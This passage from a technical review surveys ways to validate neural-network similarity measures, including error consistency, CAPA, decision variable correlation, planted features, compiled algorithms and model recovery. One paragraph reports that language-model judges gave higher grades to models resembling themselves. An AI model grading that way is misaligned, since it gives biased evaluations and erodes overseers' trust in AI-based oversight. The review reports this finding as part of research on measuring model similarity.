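| 62.5% and 37.5% | 0.469 | −0.88 | 0.53 |

A five-point accuracy gap between two classifiers lowers the maximum possible $\kappa$ much more near perfect accuracy than near 75%. $\kappa$ is 0 if only one classifier is always right, and undefined if both are.

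Klein and colleagues also give $\kappa$ a more concrete meaning. Suppose the second classifier copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on a random share $p_{\text{copy}}$ of inputs and otherwise responds independently. If $a$ is the first classifier's accuracy and $b$ is the accuracy the second ends up with, then

$$\kappa=p_{\text{copy}}\cdot\frac{2a(1-a)}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

When the two classifiers are equally accurate, the fraction is 1 and $\kappa$ equals the share of copied results. The classifiers in the first example agree as often as they would if one copied the other's results on 26% of the images.

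The fraction is also 1 when the first classifier is right exactly half the time, whatever the accuracy of the second. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing images that the reference, in their case people, classifies with 50% accuracy. This makes $\kappa$ easier to interpret but does not remove the limit on its value. A classifier with 90% accuracy can reach a $\kappa$ of at most 0.2 against such a reference.

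### Confidence intervals and what they changed

A few images can change $\kappa$ considerably, because shared errors are rare. Klein and colleagues measure this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw $n$ inputs with replacement, keeping the two classifiers' results for each input together, and recompute $\kappa$. They repeat this many times and take the central 95% of the values as the confidence interval. If a published score is an average over several people or types of distortion, they repeat the entire calculation for every resample.

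For the example with $\kappa=0.26$, a standard large-sample formula gives a confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.38 with 1,000 images. If both accuracies were 75%, the interval would shrink to about 0.20 to 0.33. When accuracy is close to 100%, small samples also produce estimates that are too low on average, because some resamples contain no errors from one of the classifiers and so give a $\kappa$ of 0. Klein and colleagues recommend testing each classifier on at least 1,000 inputs, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%.

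They applied the method to a benchmark from 2021 that ranks 52 networks by their error consistency with people on distorted images. The finding that people are more consistent with each other than with networks held up. The differences between networks were much less certain, since every network's interval overlapped its neighbour's. The average Kendall correlation between the published ranking and the resampled ones was 0.88, which means that about 94% of pairs kept their order. (Klein and colleagues give this share as 88%, but $\tau$ is the difference between the shares of pairs in the same and the opposite order.)

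The effect was larger in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour. One network was clearly the most consistent with people, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second. Brain-Score doesn't store the networks' individual responses, so these intervals come from responses simulated with the copying model and assumed accuracies. Anyone who uses error consistency as a ground truth faces the same problem, because a similarity measure cannot reliably reproduce an order that would change with another sample of images.

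### Different wrong answers and uncertain ones

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they are different. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, address this with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which they developed for language models answering multiple-choice questions. If the models give option $o$ of question $x$ the probabilities $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$, observed agreement is the probability that they would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

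$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}}=\frac1n\sum_x\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

For chance agreement, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities the models give to the correct option. Independent models would spread the rest evenly over the wrong options, so with $k$ options per question

$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1},\qquad \text{CAPA}=\frac{c^{p}_{\text{obs}}-c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}{1-c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}.$$

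Suppose two models are fully confident and answer the same 60% of four-option questions correctly, but always choose different wrong options on the rest. Their error consistency is 1, but their CAPA is $(0.6-0.413)/(1-0.413)\approx 0.32$.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can be 0 even for two identical models. This happens if both give the correct option a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong options 0.1 on every question, since observed and chance agreement are then both 0.52. A similarity measure would correctly give a distance of 0 between these models, as would the Jensen-Shannon divergence. CAPA thus partly reflects how confident the models are, so it is safer to use it as a target together with the divergence.

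Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study language models as judges of other models' answers. Nine judges, without access to the correct answers, graded 39 models on 8,707 exam questions. Judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between grade and CAPA. More accurate models also deserve higher grades, and when the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. CAPA was therefore not independent of accuracy, even though it corrects for chance agreement, so an experimenter who uses it as a target still has to control for accuracy.

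### Comparing graded evidence

Two networks can have the same evidence about every image and still make different errors if they use different thresholds for choosing a class. Suppose the evidence that an image shows a dog rather than a cat is normally distributed, with a mean of 1 for dogs and −1 for cats and a standard deviation of 1. One network answers "dog" whenever the evidence exceeds −1, and the other only when it exceeds 1. Each is right on about 74% of images, but their $\kappa$ is −0.24. Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as a necessary condition for similar strategies, but in this example the errors are inconsistent only because the thresholds differ.

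Decision variable correlation directly compares the evidence behind two networks' decisions. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, estimate it from hidden activations. For each pair of classes, they reduce each network's representation to 25 principal components and find the direction that best separates the two classes. An image's position along this direction is its decision variable. They correlate the two networks' decision variables over the images of each class separately, then average over classes and pairs of classes.

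Noise lowers such a correlation, so Qian and colleagues split each network's neurons into two halves and estimate the decision variable from each half. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the estimates for one network and $B_1$ and $B_2$ those for the other, the corrected correlation is

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\big[r(A_1,B_1)\,r(A_1,B_2)\,r(A_2,B_1)\,r(A_2,B_2)\big]^{1/4}}{\big[r(A_1,A_2)\,r(B_1,B_2)\big]^{1/2}} .$$

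For example, if every correlation between the networks is 0.4 and the halves of each network correlate at 0.8, the result is 0.5.

They applied this to 43 image classifiers and to recordings from two monkeys viewing 3,200 images. The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57, and the average correlation between a network and a monkey was 0.29. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less similar to the monkeys ($r=-0.70$). With only two monkeys, 0.57 is an uncertain estimate of how similar two brains are.

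Unlike Geirhos and colleagues, Qian and colleagues found that networks were not much more similar to each other than the two monkeys were. The accuracy gap partly explains why the findings differ. When Qian and colleagues re-examined responses to line drawings, $\kappa$ was low where accuracies differed greatly. They also traced the high scores between networks to a shared decision bias. The networks had learned 1,000 classes, and the original analysis averaged their probabilities into 16 broader categories, which made the networks favour the same categories. When Qian and colleagues replaced this averaging with a newly trained classifier, the scores became largely consistent with those from the monkey experiment.

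Shared bias makes networks behave alike, so a target meant to capture behaviour should include it, but it confounds comparisons of the evidence that networks extract from images.

The version based on hidden activations has the same limitation as probes when used as a target for similarity measures, because the network may not use the evidence that a newly fitted readout extracts. Using the network's own log-odds between two classes as the decision variable keeps the target closer to behaviour.

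### A topological measure tested against disagreement

Barannikov and colleagues proposed representation topology divergence in 2022 and compared it with prediction disagreement. The measure checks whether inputs form the same clusters in two representations. As Klabunde and colleagues describe it, one first computes the Euclidean distances between inputs in each representation and divides them by their 90th percentile. One then links all inputs closer than a threshold $\alpha$ and raises $\alpha$ so that separate clusters gradually merge.

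Two clusters may merge at a lower threshold if one also adds the links from the other representation. If they merge at $\alpha_1$ with these extra links and at $\alpha_2$ without them, the difference is a sign that the representations group the inputs differently. The divergence adds up these differences,

$$b(X,Y)=\sum(\alpha_2-\alpha_1),$$

and averages the result over random subsets of the inputs, by default ten subsets of 500. Because $b(X,Y)$ and $b(Y,X)$ can differ, the final score is the average of the two directions. It is 0 for equivalent representations.

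*Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, reports that the divergence between trained networks correlated well with the disagreement between their predictions, but adds that the relationship needs more experiments. Both quantities can depend on training progress. In two convolutional networks, the divergence between a layer's current and final activations fell during training, and predictions also tend to approach their final values. Networks at different stages of training could therefore show a high correlation even if the measure detected only their training stage.

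*Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) points out that the divergence has no upper limit and depends on the number of inputs, and proposes a normalized alternative. A rank correlation doesn't need an upper limit, but every pair must use the same number of inputs. ReSi tested many similarity measures at once against output differences.

### Running the test

The following procedure avoids most of these problems:

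1. Choose at least 1,000 inputs on which the networks make errors, ideally with accuracies of around 75%. If they do better than 90% on ordinary test data, use harder or distorted inputs.
2. Compute the disagreement rate and $\kappa$ between networks that differ only in their seed.
3. Limit the comparison to networks with similar accuracy. With accuracies of 75% and 73%, for instance, $\kappa$ can still reach 0.95. If there are too few such networks, control for the accuracy gap with a partial rank correlation.
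4. Compute the representational distance and the behavioural target for every pair, and correlate them. Shuffle whole networks to get a p-value, and resample both networks and inputs to get an interval.

The choice of inputs can change the result of the comparison. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted image distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy. Under the most severe distortions, people performed at chance and their errors were hardly consistent with each other's, so errors on such images are useless as a target. Whether convolutional networks or vision transformers matched people's errors more closely also depended on whether the distortions were moderate or strong, though the paper's abstract and introduction are inconsistent about which type matched better at which level. An experimenter should therefore report the correlation separately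 for each level of difficulty.

Xu and colleagues also use misclassification agreement, which is how often two classifiers predict the same wrong class when both are wrong. Like CAPA, it complements $\kappa$, but it doesn't need probabilities.

The 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues show how large the seed baseline can be. Their accuracies on MNLI were around 84%, and two models disagreed on 6.9% of the examples on average. On average, they therefore agreed on correctness for at least 93.1% of the examples, compared with 73% by chance, which gives an average $\kappa$ of at least about 0.74. If two models with different training data disagreed on 8% of the examples, only about one percentage point of that would be beyond the disagreement that the seed alone produces.

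If the networks differ only in their random seeds, the amount of disagreement may vary too little from pair to pair. Adding networks with other architectures or training data widens the range, but the experimenter should then also compute the correlation within each family of similar networks, because the overall correlation may only reflect differences between families.

The activations used for the similarity scores can come from the same distorted images as the predictions or from ordinary images. Using the distorted images tests whether the measure tracks behaviour on those images. Ordinary images make the test harder because the measure then has to predict behaviour on unfamiliar data, as in the HANS benchmark.

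### Agreement between networks that work differently

If two networks agree on all of 10,000 randomly chosen test images, their disagreement rate on further images from the same source is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to images from other sources. For example, the colour and digit networks of Smith and colleagues can agree on every image in which each digit has its usual colour, but they would disagree on a 0 in the colour of a 1.

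Two networks that agree on every possible input may still use different mechanisms. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always return the same result. A similarity measure that correctly rated them as different would score worse in a test that uses prediction agreement as the target.

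## Testing on networks with planted features or known algorithms

Smith and colleagues knew which feature their colour and digit networks used because they controlled the training data. Experimenters can also plant several features in one network, or build a chosen algorithm into its weights, and check whether similarity scores reflect the known differences.

### An easy and a hard feature in one network

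In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features of an input, each through its own output. In the basic experiment, the input was a list of 32 binary values. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The remaining 27 entries were noise. The two features were statistically independent, and a four-layer network learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs.

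Both features had the same role in the network's output, so one might expect them to take up similar amounts of the last hidden layer. To check this, the team predicted the layer's activations from the value of one feature alone. If $x(s)$ is the layer's centred response to input $s$ and $\hat x_f(s)$ is the best linear prediction of it from feature $f$, the feature's share of the variance is

$$R_f^2=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|x(s)-\hat x_f(s)\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|x(s)\|^2}.$$

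*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses the same experiment, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only around 5%. When the team kept only the two largest principal components, the network's accuracy on the easy feature remained perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components.

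The network relied on the hard feature despite its small share. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the layer's average activations with and without a feature, then added it to the layer's activations or subtracted it from them. This could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every input while leaving its answer about the other feature unchanged. Reversing the answer took a smaller change for the hard feature than for the easy one.

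Learning order accounts for part of the imbalance. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it.

A hard feature can also be computed in more than one way. For example, "exactly one of X and Y is true" can be computed as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", which have different intermediate results. The team therefore measured how much variance all possible patterns of the four relevant entries explained together. The gap disappeared when they used this broader measure and trained the hard feature first.

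The bias towards easy features appeared in many settings but not all, so an experimenter can't use difficulty alone to predict which feature will dominate. Fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature with the Adam optimizer and moderate rates of dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. When the task was to classify an object's colour, texture and shape, ordinary convolutional networks favoured colour, the easiest feature to learn. Residual networks favoured shape, the hardest, although this preference reversed in a version of the task with several objects.

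### How the dominant feature affects similarity scores

Suppose one network's layer has two directions, an easy feature with variance 10 and a hard one with variance 1. A second network computes only the easy feature and a third only the hard one. The first network shares exactly one of its two features with each of the others. With many inputs spread evenly over the four combinations of feature values, the scores in this invented example are:

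| Measure | Both features vs easy only | Both features vs hard only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| RSA with Euclidean distance | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, after scaling | 0.09 | 1.40 |
| Mean CCA, averaged over the wider layer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only mean CCA treats the two comparisons alike, because it does not weight directions by their variance.

Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA in trained networks. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. The 2024 experiments covered many pairs of features, with five seeds per pair. Two networks that both computed sums like the hard feature were less similar to each other than each was to a network that computed only easy features. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance gave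 much the same result.

Seed baselines can mislead when networks trained on a hard task have low similarity across seeds, because a network that cannot do the task may be more similar to them than they are to each other. Lampinen and colleagues report such a case, in which networks trained on several easy tasks were more similar to networks trained on several hard tasks than the hard-task networks were to each other.

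The low RSA scores for the hard-task networks may be correct, because a planted feature determines what a network computes but not how. The high score in the comparison with the easy-only network is stronger evidence against RSA, because one network computes a feature that the other lacks.

### Six algorithms for the same task

Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote each algorithm in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and compiled the program into a transformer's weights. This fixed the steps each network follows as well as its result.

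One of the four sorting programs sorts the list and checks that odd and even numbers alternate. Ten sorted numbers between 1 and 10 alternate this way only if each number appears once. One of the two counting programs replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and looks for repeats.

Compiled transformers have unusual weights, so Sun and Toneva trained 100 variants of each with more realistic weights. The variants had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads and embedding widths from 32 to 2,048. To make the variants follow the program, they trained them with interchange interventions, which run a network on one input but replace some of its internal activations with those from another input. Each variant was trained to match the output the program would give if the value at the corresponding step were also replaced with the value from the other input.

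Sun and Toneva then compared two algorithms by a procedure they call congruity:

1. Draw two networks, $a$ and $a'$, that run the first algorithm and two, $b$ and $b'$, that run the second.
2. Give one point if $a$ is at least as close to $a'$ as it is to $b$.
3. Give one point if $b$ is at least as close to $b'$ as it is to $a$.
4. Repeat this $n$ times with new draws and divide the total by $n$. The average $m$ lies between 0 and 2, and

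$$\text{congruity}=1-|m-1| .$$

The distance in steps 2 and 3 is the error left when linear maps predict the hidden activations of each network from those of the other. If the two algorithms are the same, $a'$ and $b$ are equally likely to be closer to $a$, so $m$ and congruity are both about 1. If networks with the same algorithm are always closer to each other, $m$ is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva found high congruity between variants of the same algorithm. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, which means that the network with the same algorithm was closer in about 79% of comparisons. Between sorting and counting algorithms it averaged 0.01, or about 99.5% of comparisons. The distance separated sorting from counting almost perfectly but was less reliable at telling one sorting program from another, which makes sense because all four compute a sorted list along the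 way. If the average of 0.43 includes the four comparisons of an algorithm with itself, at about 1 each, the average between different sorting programs is only about 0.24.

Networks that implemented the same algorithm differed widely in size, so architecture alone probably doesn't explain the result. But training forced their activations to follow the program's intermediate values. A network trained only on the task might represent those values less cleanly, and the distance might then perform worse.

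### Why congruity needs sets of networks

The congruity procedure needs more than a single pair of networks, because it uses other networks to gauge how large a distance is. A seed baseline does this too, but it doesn't guarantee that all the seeds learned the same algorithm. To compare two individual networks, Sun and Toneva first generate a set from each by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.

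Reducing the two comparisons to one number can hide a difference between the sets. Suppose the networks with the first algorithm form a tight cluster and those with the second are scattered around it in many directions. Each network in the cluster is closer to the rest of the cluster than to the scattered networks, so step 2 always gives a point. Each scattered network is also closer to the cluster than to the other scattered networks, so step 3 never gives a point. Then $m=1$ and congruity is 1, although the sets are easy to tell apart. Reporting the results of steps 2 and 3 separately would reveal the difference.

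The use of sets comes from Sun and Toneva's definition of interpretive equivalence. They call a description of a network's algorithm an interpretation, and any network that fits the description an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. To allow for degrees, the team measures how far an implementation of one can be from the nearest implementation of the other. Call the largest such distance, in either direction, $d_{\text{interp}}$. Under some assumptions, the distance $d_{\text{repr}}$ between the two networks' representations limits it from both sides:

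$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}}-e}{L+1}\;\le\;d_{\text{interp}}\;\le\;d_{\text{repr}}+\kappa_1+\kappa_2+e+2\omega .$$

Here $e$ combines the difference between the networks' outputs with the error in relating their hidden layers linearly to those outputs. $L$ is the largest factor by which a small change in a network's internal workings can be magnified in its representation. $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the spreads of the two interpretations' implementations, and $\omega$ is the error from judging implementations by their representations.

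The lower limit means that very different representations are evidence of different algorithms, as long as $e$ and $L$ are small. Similar representations are evidence of the same algorithm only if $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are also small. A loose description such as "sorts the list" has many implementations, so its $\kappa$ is large and the upper limit is of little use.

The description must also have a fixed level of detail. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, count as the same algorithm if each is described as a single step from an unsorted list to a sorted one. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, all networks with the same outputs count as equivalent, because each can be described as a single step from input to output.

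### Comparing GPT-2 with Pythia

Sun and Toneva also tried congruity on language models that weren't built to run a particular algorithm. The task was indirect-object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". Earlier studies had traced the components that do this, called the model's circuit. Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in GPT-2 small and medium. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of all sizes shared a circuit that differed from GPT-2's.

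For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten implementations by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with the outputs for a sentence in which the two names were swapped. They then computed distances on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

Two pairs did not fit the pattern, because congruity was raised between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium and between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva have no firm explanation, but they suggest that the heads that copy the correct name to the output may be subtly similar in these models.

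This is weaker evidence than the results for sorting and counting, because models in the same family have similar architectures and training data as well as a shared circuit. A distance that depended only on family would produce much the same averages. A better test would use models from different families with the same circuit, or models from one family with different circuits.

### Fixed points in recurrent networks

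In recurrent networks, researchers can study mechanism by following how the hidden state changes over time. The state at each step depends on the previous state and the current input, $h_t=F(h_{t-1},x_t)$. A fixed point is a state that stays the same, or nearly the same, while the input is constant. If a fixed point is stable, nearby states move towards it, so the network can use it to store a memory.

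In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four regularization strengths, and trained each combination from 30 seeds. One task was to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three input channels.

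Three such values have eight possible combinations, and a typical network stored them as eight stable fixed points, roughly at the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between these directed the state to the right corner when an input changed. To compare networks, the team started each one 100 times near each of its fixed points and recorded where its state went. This gave a table of the probabilities of moving from one fixed point to another, and the distance between two networks was the distance between their tables.

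By this distance, all the architectures had very similar solutions. But SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar groupings. Someone relying on either measure could have concluded that the architectures solved the task in different ways.

The contrast was less complete in a task where the networks had to add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other. The arrangement of fixed points grouped the networks by activation function, though not strongly by architecture. The simplest architecture also kept its running total along a single direction, while the more complex ones spread it over several. The networks used essentially the same strategy, but some of the differences SVCCA detected may have been in how they carried it out.

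On the same task, the average canonical correlation could be higher between trained and untrained networks than between trained networks with different activation functions. The measure is hard to defend here because the untrained networks could not do the task.

The fixed-point comparison is limited to networks with the same number of fixed points. For the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the networks that didn't have the most common number, which were less than 10% of the total. These may have been the networks with the most unusual mechanisms.

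Ostrow and colleagues introduced dynamical similarity analysis in 2023 to compare how activity changes over time without first finding fixed points. In the version that *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) describes, one fits a matrix $A$ to each network that predicts its activity at the next time step from its current activity. The distance between networks $X$ and $Y$ is

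$$d(A_X,A_Y)=\min_{C^\top C=I}\|A_X-CA_YC^{-1}\|_F .$$

The distance is zero if a rotation or reflection of the activation space turns one network's dynamics into the other's. It resembles the Procrustes distance, but compares the rules for moving from one state to the next instead of the states themselves.

The formula is still sensitive to stretching. Suppose a network with two neurons turns its state by 90 degrees at every step. A second network does the same thing, but its first neuron's activations are twice as large. The matrices are

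$$A_X=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and their distance is about 1.12, although the networks differ only in scale. *Beyond DSA* (2026) proposes a comparison based on conjugacy, in which two systems match if an invertible change of coordinates turns one into the other. By that standard, these two networks are the same.

### Are the clock and the pizza different algorithms?

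A test against known algorithms depends on correctly labeling which algorithm each network uses. These labels can be uncertain even for modular addition, which computes the remainder of $a+b$ after division by a fixed number $p$. For example, a 12-hour clock uses $p=12$, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with $p=59$ and concluded that the transformers learned at least two algorithms.

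Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle, with number $a$ at angle $wa$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/p$. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points:

$$\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)=\cos\big(w(a+b)\big).$$

The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. On a clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of half past twelve, and doubling that angle gives 1. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. A network can compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

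The algorithms give different scores to a possible answer $c$:

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

In a pizza network, the score of the correct answer therefore depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with distance irrelevance, which is low when the distance matters. They also used gradient symmetry, which measures whether small changes to the two inputs have the same effect on a score. The pizza algorithm should have symmetric gradients because it uses only the sum of the two points.

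Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in a transformer with constant attention, which weights both inputs equally, and the clock algorithm in one with ordinary attention. After they isolated single circles in the first network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. However, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues used only inputs and outputs to check that a later layer doubled the angle, and did not work out how it did so.

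Two papers from 2025 argue that the networks share one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes it as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisions. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers. In one group from a pizza network, for example, a neuron that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to the numbers four above and below it. Combining groups with different spacings leaves a single answer. The paper finds this pattern in both kinds of network.

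Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, looked at the geometry of whole groups of neurons. They model a neuron's input, before its nonlinearity, as a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. If both waves have the same shift $\phi$, then

$$\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi)=\cos\phi\,(\cos wa+\cos wb)-\sin\phi\,(\sin wa+\sin wb).$$

Every neuron in the group is then a weighted sum of the same two quantities, whatever its shift. These quantities are twice the coordinates of the pizza midpoint, so the group's activations form a flat disc. If the two shifts are independent, the activations span four dimensions and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither shape is the circle that the clock algorithm would produce.

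The team tested this on a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published:

| | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | constant | learned |
| Gradient symmetry | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Variance of a neuron group in its first two components | over 99% | over 99% |
| Shape of the group's activations | disc | disc |

Both sets of results can be correct. The disc shows that the two networks have similar geometry at one layer, but their scores depend on the inputs in different ways. Whether this means the networks implement different algorithms depends on the level of description, as in Sun and Toneva's definition.

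In the newer argument, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer a shared algorithm largely from shared geometry. If an experimenter used their labels and found that CKA gave the two networks a high score, this would hardly be independent evidence that CKA tracks mechanism. Zhong and colleagues derive their labels from outputs and gradients, so the labels are more independent of the measure, but a low score might then reflect only a difference in detail within one algorithm.

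### When several algorithms fit one network

Even a complete analysis of a network may not settle which algorithm it runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first searched for parts of the network that gave the right output on their own. Many parts did so without error, and the neurons in each could be read as more than one arrangement of logic gates.

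Méloux and colleagues then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and each matched several different sets of neurons. They call this non-identifiability, because more than one explanation can pass the accepted tests.

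Even when the experimenter knows which program a network came from, a second program may fit the network equally well. For instance, some of Sun and Toneva's sorting networks might also implement another sorting program, which would raise the congruity between the two programs. The similarity measure would then be right not to separate them, even though their labels differ.

Méloux and colleagues chose tiny networks so that they could list all the explanations. Fewer explanations may fit when the task is larger and has more intermediate steps. An experimenter can check this by using interchange interventions to test every planted network against every candidate algorithm, and can then keep only the networks that fit their planted algorithm and no other.

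## Recovering which network or family produced a representation

Researchers may disagree about which algorithm a network runs, but they know for certain which network produced the activations they recorded. Model recovery uses this as its ground truth:

1. Choose a set of candidate networks.
2. Take one of them, or a copy trained from another seed, as the target.
3. Treat the target as unknown and score every candidate against it.
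4. Check whether the true source gets the highest score.
5. Repeat with the other candidates as sources. The recovery rate is the share of correct answers, and guessing among $N$ candidates gives $1/N$.

Model recovery matters most in neuroscience, where researchers often treat the network that best matches a brain as evidence of how the brain works. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) points out that nobody knows the true model behind real recordings, so benchmarks can only rank models against each other. It instead uses a simulated zebrafish in which every connection is known.

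### Replacing the brain with a known network

In Brain-Score, networks with very different architectures predict activity in the visual cortex of macaques almost equally well. Their scores had a standard deviation of only 0.016 to 0.023 in three of the four brain areas. The architectures may be equally good models, or the scoring method may be unable to tell them apart. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested the second possibility by replacing the brain with a known network.

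Han and colleagues used six candidates: three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a recurrent network (CORnet-S), a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which uses fully connected layers to combine information across image patches. Each target had the same architecture and training data as one candidate but a different seed, except that the target and candidate Mixers had identical weights. They recorded responses to 3,200 images of synthetic objects and sampled 3,000 neurons from each target layer, because brain recordings also cover only some of the neurons.

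They scored the candidates with linear CKA and with ridge regression, which predicted each sampled neuron's responses from a candidate's layer. The regression score was the median correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out images.

Regression found the right architecture for most target layers but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For example, it confused ResNet18 with CORnet-S, which would lead a researcher to conclude that the target had recurrent connections when it had none. CKA gave the true source the highest score for every target, although some wrong candidates scored nearly as high. The margin was larger when Han and colleagues used all the target's neurons.

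To compare different kinds of images, they used an identifiability index,

$$\frac{s_{\text{true}}-\bar s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{true}}+\bar s_{\text{other}}},$$

where $s_{\text{true}}$ is the true source's score and $\bar s_{\text{other}}$ is the average score of the other candidates. The index was higher for photographs and synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise. Han and colleagues recommend more natural images for this reason.

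However, there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 of each other kind, and chance CKA is higher with fewer images. Suppose that with unlimited images the true source would score 0.9 and the others 0.6, for an index of 0.2. If chance alone produces a CKA of 0.5, the scores rise to about 0.95 and 0.80, and the index falls to 0.09. Using 135 images of every kind would show how much of the difference comes from the images' content.

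In a harder test, Han and colleagues left the target's architecture out of the candidates and asked only whether the target was a convolutional network or a transformer. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets. Of the 54 layers listed for the three targets, the two groups' average scores did not differ significantly at 15 with CKA and at 10 with regression. Even where the averages differed, individual scores from the two groups usually overlapped, so a researcher with only a few candidates of each type could easily pick the wrong type.

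### Recovering the source of simulated human judgements

Unlike people, the targets in those experiments always gave the same response to the same image. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, therefore simulated human judgements with a realistic amount of noise. They used the THINGS odd-one-out task, where a person sees three photographs of objects and picks the one that fits least well with the other two.

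They predicted these choices from the final representation $X$ of a vision network. After multiplying $X$ by a matrix of adjustable weights $W$, they computed the inner products between images, $S=XWW^\top X^\top$. The probability of choosing image $a$ from images $a$, $b$ and $c$ is then

$$p(a)=\frac{\exp(S_{bc}/T)}{\exp(S_{ab}/T)+\exp(S_{ac}/T)+\exp(S_{bc}/T)} .$$

Image $a$ is thus the likely choice when $b$ and $c$ are similar to each other. A higher $T$ makes the choices more random.

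For each of 20 networks, Avitan and Golan fitted $W$ to about 4.5 million human judgements. They then set $T$ so that the simulated choices were as predictable as human ones. When many people judged the same images, a person's choice matched the majority choice of the others 67.8% of the time.

In each simulation, Avitan and Golan used one fitted network to generate choices for new sets of three images. They then fitted a new $W$ to these choices for each of the 20 networks, including the source of the choices, starting from the network's original representations. Recovery succeeded if the source best predicted choices about images not used in the fit. They ran 600 simulations, 30 for each source, at each of 18 data sizes.

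The recovery rate was below 20% with a few thousand training trials, compared with 5% for guessing. It was below 50% with 100,000 trials and below 80% even with 4.2 million.

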